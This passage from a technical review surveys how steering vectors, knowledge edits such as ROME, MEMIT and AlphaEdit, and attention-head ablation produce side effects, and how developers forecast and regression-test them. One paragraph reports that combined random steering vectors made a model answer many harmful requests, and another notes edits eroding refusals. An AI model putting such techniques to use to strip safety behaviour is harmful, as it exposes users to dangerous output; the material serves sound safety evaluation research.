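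For forecasting, it is more useful to know how the vectors developers actually use behave at the strengths they use. Ong and colleagues answer this fairly well for difference-of-means vectors. They found that side effects stayed nearly linear within the range of strengths that kept the text coherent. They set that range partly by requiring that steering raise the text's perplexity under the unsteered model by at most 20%. Their results don't cover vectors trained by gradient descent.

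The relationship stops being linear at higher strengths. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20 and found that most traits grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout this range. Forecasts and test results from one strength may therefore no longer apply if a developer later triples the strength because the effect is too weak.

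The same vector at the same strength can also affect prompts differently. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) describes vectors that work on one prompt and fail on another. Representing each concept as a single direction does not explain this variation. The forecaster predicts an average over many prompts, so its forecast does not reveal a side effect that is severe on only a few.

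### Using several vectors at once

Ong and colleagues steered one behavior at a time, so their near-linear results do not show that the effects of combined vectors add up. Experiments with combinations suggest that they often don't. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply adding personality vectors made the text incoherent before it changed the model's personality much. Vectors trained in sequence worked better together than vectors trained separately.

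*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* recommends limiting each vector's strength and making the vectors orthogonal before combining them. This made steering several traits at once more reliable, but some interference remained.

Combinations can also be more dangerous than their parts. Korznikov and colleagues combined 20 random vectors that each made a model answer the same harmful request. The combined vector made the model answer many more harmful requests, including ones they had not used to choose the vectors. A developer using a brevity vector and a politeness vector together therefore needs to test the pair, even if each has passed every test alone.

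## Knowledge edits: which other facts change

A knowledge edit shifts the model's activations most on text about the edited subject, whereas a steering vector shifts them equally at every token. A formula gives the size of the edit's shift on any other text, so a developer can calculate part of the side effect before making the edit.

### Writing a fact into a matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after testing where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name recovered much of the lost probability, so the team concluded that these MLPs retrieve facts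 about the subject.

ROME treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject evokes, and the value is the resulting output, $Wk$. To find the key $k_*$ for the edited subject, ROME places 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averages the activations at the end of the name. Gradient descent then finds a new value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The search is also designed to preserve how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that, for example, the model still calls the Eiffel Tower a tower.

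The last step is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the missing part of the value, and let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text. In effect, ROME solves

$$\min_{\Delta W} \lVert \Delta W K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta W k_* = r$$

The disturbance depends on $K$ only through the key covariance $C = KK^\top$, which records how strongly neurons fire, alone and together. At the minimum, $\Delta W C = m k_*^\top$ for some vector $m$, so $\Delta W = m k_*^\top C^{-1}$. The constraint fixes $m$ and gives

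$$\Delta W = \frac{r\, k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

### How much of the edit leaks

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does to it:

$$\Delta W k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\; r$$

Every key gets a push in the same direction, $r$, and the fraction sets its size. For the edited key the fraction is 1.

For example, a layer might have two neurons, an edited key $k_* = (1, 1)$ and another key $k = (1, 0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction is 1/2, so half the edit leaks. If the first neuron is more active in ordinary text, with $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, the top of the fraction is 1/4 and the bottom is 1/4 + 1 = 5/4, so 20% leaks.

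That protection makes the edit affect some other keys more. With the second $C$, the key $(0, 1)$ receives 80% of the edit instead of 50%, because ROME moves the change into directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia, so patterns that occur mainly in computer code or conversation may get little protection.

Estimating $C$ can take longer than making the edits. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate that it usually takes 36 hours on one GPU and about 44 million keys per layer for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They got similar editing results with less than 0.3% as many keys, but did not check whether the smaller sample protects general abilities equally well.

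### Why the fraction is only a partial forecast

The fraction measures the push at one layer, but the push's effect on the answer depends on later layers. A leak of 20% might leave the old answer in place if it was much more likely than any other, or change it if two answers were nearly tied.

The formula also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject. A transformer computes each token's representation from that token and earlier ones, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" produce the same key at the end of the name. The edit therefore changes the layer's output at that point identically for both prompts, although only the first answer should change. Whether the height answer stays the same depends on the choice of $v_*$ and how later layers use it.

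Edits have less effect on facts about other subjects. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". For each edit, they checked similar subjects, such as other physicists, and counted how often the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. After a single ROME edit, this neighborhood score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact cut it to 40.4% and 10.3%.

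### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with MEMIT. With the new facts' keys in the columns of $K_1$ and the missing parts of their values in $R$, the update to a layer is

$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average key covariance multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against changes to old ones, whereas ROME forces the new fact in exactly. A higher $\lambda$ protects old facts more but writes new ones more weakly. In the two-neuron example with $C_0 = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, the edited key gets 56% of the requested change and $(1, 0)$ gets 11%. The change at $(1, 0)$ is still 20% of the change at the edited key, so for a single edit MEMIT reduces the leak only by making the edit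 weaker.

MEMIT reduces the shortfall by spreading the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. It edits them in order and recalculates the activations after each edit, because changing one layer changes the input to the next.

AlphaEdit puts a stricter limit on the update. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix $K_0$ and build a projection $P$ that removes every direction those keys use. The projected update satisfies

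$$\Delta W P K_0 = 0$$

so the layer's output for the sampled keys stays the same. An additional penalty protects facts from earlier edits. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions with a covariance below 0.01 as free, and the protected keys can still move slightly.

The table compares the leaks in the two-neuron example, as a share of the push on the edited key. For AlphaEdit, $(1, 0)$ is the key to preserve.

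| Other key | ROME, $C$ = identity | ROME, $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| $(0, 1)$ | 50% | 80% | 100% |

AlphaEdit fully protects the listed key but makes the result for the unlisted one worse. Real layers have thousands of neurons and much more room for edits, but the guarantee still covers only the sampled keys. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the neighborhood score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, 51.6% with MEMIT, and 49.4% with ROME.

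### Ripple effects

When a fact is edited, some related facts have to change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models make these changes. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions each. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
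|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

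ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the tests, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Putting the new fact in the prompt ("Imagine that...") did better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on the first LLaMA model.

Relation specificity, which measures side effects directly, was among the lowest scores. On this test, only 34% to 39% of GPT-2 XL's answers about the edited subject were correct after the edit. This fits the argument about keys, since facts about the same subject can receive the edit's full effect. It also explains how ROME can look precise on CounterFact, which tests other subjects.

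*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that each method's average RippleEdits score covers only its own successful edits, the number of which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100 in that study. When methods are compared, one that succeeds only on easy edits can therefore look better than it is.

Another problem, reported by Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *ChainEdit*, is that some questions depend on facts the model never learned. If an edit changes which university someone attended, a question about the city where that person studied also tests whether the model has learned where the university is.

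ChainEdit addresses incomplete edits by working out what a new fact implies and editing the implied facts too. For example, an edit to someone's father also changes their mother to the new father's spouse. On Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of requested edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Using a version of MEMIT that better handles several edits to one subject brought that share back up to 98.2%. Some implications remain ambiguous, and a person has to choose between them. If an edit makes two people siblings, for example, either one's father could become the father of both.

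Editing methods tested in 2026 still failed in both ways. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit had the highest rate of these negative flips, 71.2%, despite its projection.

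Edits more often damaged facts that should stay the same when those facts' keys were close to the edited key. The leakage formula would predict this, but Huang and colleagues treat the pattern as a correlation. For facts that should change, moderate closeness helped, but very close keys could interfere when the facts needed different new answers. Huang and colleagues' method plans related changes together and rejects an edit if the planned values no longer produce the intended answers. It improved RippleEdits scores for both propagation and preservation by at least 7%.

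### Collapse after thousands of edits

Small effects on unrelated keys add up over many edits. If each edit pushes an unrelated key by 1% of a full edit, in a random direction, the pushes partly cancel and their total after $n$ edits is about $\sqrt{n}$ times 1%. That is 10% after 100 edits, 45% after 2,000 and 100% after 10,000, which is as large as a deliberate edit to that key. The total grows much faster if the pushes tend to point the same way.

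*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documented the damage from applying ROME and MEMIT edits one after another. Neighborhood scores declined steadily, and models forgot earlier edits before failing more abruptly. Models edited with MEMIT forgot just over a third as many edits as those edited with ROME. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits with older methods, Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks were approaching zero. With AlphaEdit, the scores held up through 3,000 edits.

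In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores and extended the tests to 10,000 edits. They scored CounterFact by comparing the probabilities of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Edits so far | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: neighborhood | GPT-J: new facts | GPT-J: neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
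| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

GPT-J's recovery is strange, since 5,000 further edits should not repair a collapsed model. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a measurement error, so these figures are weak evidence for a limit at exactly 5,000 edits.

The general tests are more convincing because they show the decline in steps of 1,000 edits. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Although none of the edits concerned safety, the model also got worse at refusing unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound unsafe. This ability dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

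One possible cause is that AlphaEdit runs out of free directions. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, so there are at most that many independent directions, and the preserved facts already use some of them. Each earlier edit that AlphaEdit tries to protect further restricts the rest.

Even 2,000 edits may do damage that the usual scores don't detect. Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models often produced incoherent text, and fixing a fault in the text-generation code did not solve the problem. They could not tell whether the cause was another fault or the edits.

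AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 99.8% of cases, but Gemma 2 2B did so in only 45% and Phi-3 in 49%. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the assumption that the effect of a change to the matrix reaches the residual stream unchanged. The leakage fraction relies on the same assumption.

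Writing facts together can avoid some of the damage that accumulates over successive edits. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model recalled 96.7% of them after MEMIT wrote them as one batch, compared with 21.0% after ROME wrote them one by one. An operator could therefore keep the original matrices and a list of current edits, then periodically rebuild the edited model from these instead of adding to old edits. This is promising, but the operator would still need to test general abilities and refusals after each rebuild. MEMIT's accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, but that test used randomly chosen facts, which rarely reveal damage to facts closely related to the edited ones.

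### GradSim and CLaRE

Both of the main forecasters for knowledge edits give a pair of facts a similarity score before anyone changes the model. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced GradSim. For facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, it is

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

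The gradient $\nabla_\theta P$ shows how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of the answer. If two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that affects one is likely to affect the other. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, GradSim, which measures this similarity, correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit spread to facts that should change.

GradSim also helped explain some odd mistakes. After an edit to make models say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen, they completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit changed both. For facts that should stay the same, however, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. GradSim is therefore more useful for finding incomplete edits than for finding side effects.

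*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had proposed that unwanted ripple effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, turned a similar idea into a forecast, CLaRE. It runs each fact's prompt as far as the last layer thought to store facts, about a third of the way through the model, and records the residual stream $h$ at the end of the subject's name. The score is the cosine of the two vectors:

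$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The team tested it on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models. They used each of five methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT) to edit one fact in each pair. For the other fact, they measured how far the scores for all possible next tokens moved and how much the log-probability of the original answer changed. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

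| Model | Next-token scores: CLaRE | Next-token scores: GradSim | Original answer: CLaRE | Original answer: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE's correlations were 62% higher on average, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. For Llama 3, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for GradSim's gradients, which makes it practical to compare thousands of facts.

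These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would rank a random set of facts. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects under AlphaEdit, which tends to raise a correlation. Most pairs in their full collection had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, where edits changed little and there were smaller differences to rank. In a separate comparison of layers, they report lower correlations for next-token scores in Llama 3, 0.62 to 0.71, and do not explain the difference. The results do not show that similarity causes the damage, and all three models are small and old by current standards.

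### Choosing facts to protect and retest

Baser and colleagues calculated CLaRE scores for 11,427 facts and drew a graph linking each pair that scored above 0.7. Side effects of edits were usually small below that score and rose sharply above it. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was linked to 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection. A developer who plans to edit that fact could test the linked facts first and add their keys to the set that AlphaEdit preserves.

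The graph identifies facts that a person would be unlikely to pick. In GPT-J, an algorithm that finds tightly linked groups produced one cluster of 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of the cluster's links joined facts about different subjects. Baser and colleagues did not build these lists into an editing method, so it is still unknown whether protecting a cluster reduces the damage.

A high score is a reason to test a fact, but it doesn't prove that the fact will change. The facts about Denmark's and Sweden's capitals scored 0.88 in GPT-2 XL, yet changing Denmark's capital to London moved the log-probability of Stockholm by only 0.07. Low scores were more dependable, because very few low-scoring pairs showed large effects.

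CLaRE also predicts only the size of a change, not whether the right answer becomes more or less likely or whether the edit required the change. If two prompts begin with the same subject, their vectors at the end of the subject's name are identical, so CLaRE gives the pair a score of 1. Every fact whose prompt begins with the edited subject therefore needs a test, whatever its rank.

### Why cosine works better here than for steering

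Cosine was a poor guide to steering's side effects in Ong and colleagues' experiments. No study here directly compares steering with knowledge edits, but the leakage formula suggests why cosine might work better for knowledge edits. How much a knowledge edit affects another fact depends largely on how similar that fact's key is to the edited key. CLaRE's cosine uses the residual stream instead of the keys and ignores $C$, but facts with similar residual streams will tend to have similar keys.

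Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so cosine has to predict how later layers will respond to it, which is harder. The steering forecasts also had to get both the size and the direction of a change right, whereas CLaRE had to predict only the size.

Researchers could check this explanation by calculating the exact leakage fraction for Baser and colleagues' pairs with ROME. If the explanation is right, the size of that fraction should predict the changes at least as well as CLaRE does.

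## Removing attention heads: why the damage is hard to predict

Head ablation is simpler than a knowledge edit, because the software only replaces one head's output. But its side effects are harder to calculate, and no formula like the leakage fraction covers them. The damage depends partly on the replacement value and partly on how the rest of the model responds to it.

### What replaces the head's output

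Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_c(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

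Here $M(x)$ is the normal prediction for prompt $x$, $M_c(x)$ is the prediction with the head fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures the difference between them.

Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, and a head writes 9 when the subject is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result to choose the verb. A negative result favors "is" and a positive one favors "are".

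| Ablation | Value written | Score for the verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11, matching the subject | −1 or +1, always right |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Resample | 9 or 11, at random | −1 or +1, wrong half the time |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 |

The average of 10 carries no information about the current sentence, but the later layer depends on it. Without it, the model predicts "is" every time, with much higher probability than before. Mean ablation removes only the information about the subject, so the model gives both verbs equal probability. The optimal constant equals the mean here because the example is symmetric, but the two usually differ in real models.

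Li and Janson call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". They compared four ablation methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

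The ablation method also affects which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs later layers less. Rankings from zero ablation correlated at only 0.59 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A developer who plans to zero a head therefore can't rely on a test that replaced its output with the mean. An optimal constant also needs testing on other kinds of text, because it is chosen using only one kind.

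### How many heads a model can lose

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that trained translation and language models could lose a large percentage of their attention heads with little drop in performance. Some parts of the models relied more than others on having multiple heads.

Later work on generative models also found that heads differ greatly in importance. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) describes a method that removes heads to reduce gender bias but keeps those that matter most for predicting text. In five of the six models tested, the best setting protected about 30% of the heads. The other 70% aren't necessarily safe to remove together, since some may look dispensable only because other components make up for their loss.

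### Self-repair

One way to estimate a head's importance is its direct effect, the part of its output that reaches the final prediction without passing through later layers. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Head $k$ contributes

$$\text{DE}_k = \frac{w_t \cdot a_k}{s}$$

to the logit of token $t$, where $a_k$ is the head's output, $w_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, and $s$ is a scaling factor that depends on the size of the residual stream. If nothing else in the model changed, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly this amount.

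Later components often change in ways that offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers had earlier suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

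Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, including a million tokens for the open model Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

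When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the rest of the model compensated, an effect called self-repair. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. The average amount of self-repair is therefore a poor predictor of how removing a head will affect any particular answer.

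Part of the effect comes from normalization. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller $s$ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier signals. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

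Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the cancelling is always present. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, each of which relied heavily on one or two neurons. They varied the signal in those neurons from $\lambda = 1$, its normal value, to $\lambda = -1$, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ closely followed a straight line:

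$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 normally and +0.2 when the signal is removed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set $\lambda$ to a different value on each prompt, which could explain some of the noise in earlier results.

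This also suggests a way to forecast self-repair. The size of $\gamma_r$ correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely the component's input weights matched the output of the main neurons. Researchers can calculate that match without running the model, but it gives only a rough ranking and doesn't show whether a component opposes the signal or reinforces it.

### Larger models may repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task and measured how far that name's logit lead over the wrong name fell. For a fair comparison, they considered ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each model. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original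 score. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38 logits.

Much of the difference came from heads that suppress a name the model is about to repeat. In the small model, these heads normally reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, so a weaker retrieval signal could release a lot of suppression. In the largest model, they reduced it by only 0.2. A developer who tries an ablation on a small model to save money could therefore underestimate the damage to a larger one. The evidence covers one narrow task, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

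Self-repair may also be weak or absent for some abilities. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit, or set of connected components, that four models used to represent whether something is animate. A search of the remaining connections found no compact backup, but it could have missed a more widely distributed one.

### Retrieval heads have several jobs

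Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in the text into the answer. Researchers find them by hiding a sentence in a long document, asking the model about it, and recording which heads attend to the words it copies. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that about 5% of all heads are retrieval heads.

When the researchers disabled retrieval heads in Mistral-7B, the model also did much worse on tasks where it wrote out its reasoning, because each step has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps. It missed important details in the question and reasoned without them. Answering a question directly from the model's weights depends less on copying, so a quick test of factual recall could miss this damage.

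Models that process both images and text can lose almost all their ability to use long documents when their retrieval heads are disabled. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), disabling these heads cut scores on two long-document tests from 48.2% to 5.7% and from 71.2% to 8.9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did far less damage. Disabling the retrieval heads also lowered accuracy on reasoning tests.

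A head's name is an incomplete guide to the side effects of removing it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that tests based on exact copying can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a text. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly produces the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday, but also helps with acronyms, number comparisons and copying.

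### Three ways to forecast the damage

Direct attribution uses the direct effect as the forecast. Attribution patching also takes later layers into account, by using the gradient of a performance measure $m$ with respect to the head's output:

$$\Delta m \approx (c - a_k) \cdot \nabla_{a_k} m$$

One backward pass gives this gradient for every head. The third option is to run the model with each head removed in turn. The table compares the compute each option needs for one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

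| Forecast | Cost for all heads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | One forward pass | All changes in later layers |
| Attribution patching | One forward and one backward pass | Changes out of proportion to a small push |
| Running each ablation | 1,024 forward passes | Interactions between heads |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of removing a head from a gradient, which describes small changes, but ablation is often a large one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways the method can overlook important components. They corrected for both and gave a way to put an upper bound on the probability that any are still overlooked. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all heads with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable estimates, and using a more exact formula to recalculate only those.

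These shortcuts are useful for choosing among hundreds of heads. Once a developer has chosen one, running the full set of tests with that head ablated takes about as much compute as testing any other edit, so the developer has little reason to rely on an approximation.

### Why two ablations can do more than their sum

Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name, and the model's score is $\min(1, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$. Removing one head leaves the score at 1, but removing both cuts it to 0. If $D$ is the damage from an ablation, the interaction between heads $A$ and $B$ is

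$$I(A, B) = D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

which here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Attribution patching also predicts no damage, because a slight change to either head leaves the score at 1.

GPT-2 small has backups like this for the IOI task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing its three main name-moving heads reduced the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

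Interactions between heads can also reduce the damage. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that removing the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by 3.68. When the circuit is intact, removing the other 118 heads lowers the lead by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, those heads push the model toward the wrong name, so removing them too raises the lead by 1.08.

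Testing every pair of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 523,776 ablations, and testing larger groups would take vastly more. Gong and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation if a developer already knows which heads to remove. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head before and after removing the chosen ones, then ranks the remaining heads by how much that effect grows. The method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated from the intact model. This matters when teams make edits one after another, because the first ablation can make the model depend on a head that previously seemed idle.

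### Ablation as a fix for bias and hallucination

Researchers have proposed removing attention heads to fix biased or invented answers, but none of their experimental studies describes doing this in a deployed product.

In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of heads whose removal would reduce gender bias. Testing a single combination could take several minutes, so they trained small neural networks to predict the results and searched those predictions instead. Removing the combinations they found reduced measured bias by up to 40% across six models. The networks can predict the effects of removing several heads together, but only on bias and perplexity, so they would not reveal damage to, say, long-document use. According to *BiasGym* (2025), zeroing heads to reduce bias lowered MMLU scores by 3% on average, while steering for the same purpose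 did not lower them.

Some apparent improvements may come from damaged output. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a different method on two models and found no set of "bias heads" whose removal made answers fairer. In one test, unfairness seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers fit neither the fair nor the unfair category, and Alam attributes the drop to damaged output. Some heads also matter for safety behavior, so removing any head requires safety tests.

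Results on hallucination are more encouraging, at least for models that describe images. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a few heads made models less likely to repeat a wrong object count from the prompt, without harming ordinary counting. However, the effect depends heavily on which heads are removed. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identifies heads that promote hallucination and others that resist it. Removing the first group reduced hallucination in five models, but removing both groups often returned it to its original rate or higher.

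A lower hallucination rate can also come with a loss of useful detail. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025), suppressing the 15% of heads in each layer that attended least to the image reduced hallucination, but it also shortened the descriptions and lowered their F1 score, which also penalizes leaving out correct details. A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one, so a developer should compare descriptions of similar length before concluding that the ablation improved accuracy.

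## Regression tests for an edited model

No forecast of the side effects of steering, knowledge edits or head ablation is accurate enough to replace running the edited model. Developers therefore need a regression suite, a set of tests that they rerun after every change. The suite for an edit consists of a fixed set of prompts, answers from both the unedited and the edited model, and a rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether a changed answer is worse.

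### What to freeze

If the prompts change between runs, nobody can tell whether the edit or the new prompts caused a different score. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends a small frozen suite for products such as clinical research platforms. It includes questions with reference answers from experts, requests the system must refuse, attempts to extract fictitious patient records, and pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a patient's age. When testers find a new attack that works, they should add it to the suite.

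Zhou proposes rerunning the suite whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the document collection changes. For an edited model, a new vector, layer, strength or gate threshold should also trigger a rerun.

Developers also need to freeze the edit before testing it. *SteerCheck* (2026), a protocol for auditing steering vectors, sets the strength on neutral prompts before anyone scores the behavior of interest. A developer who adjusts the strength while watching the test scores will tend to choose a value that suits those particular test prompts.

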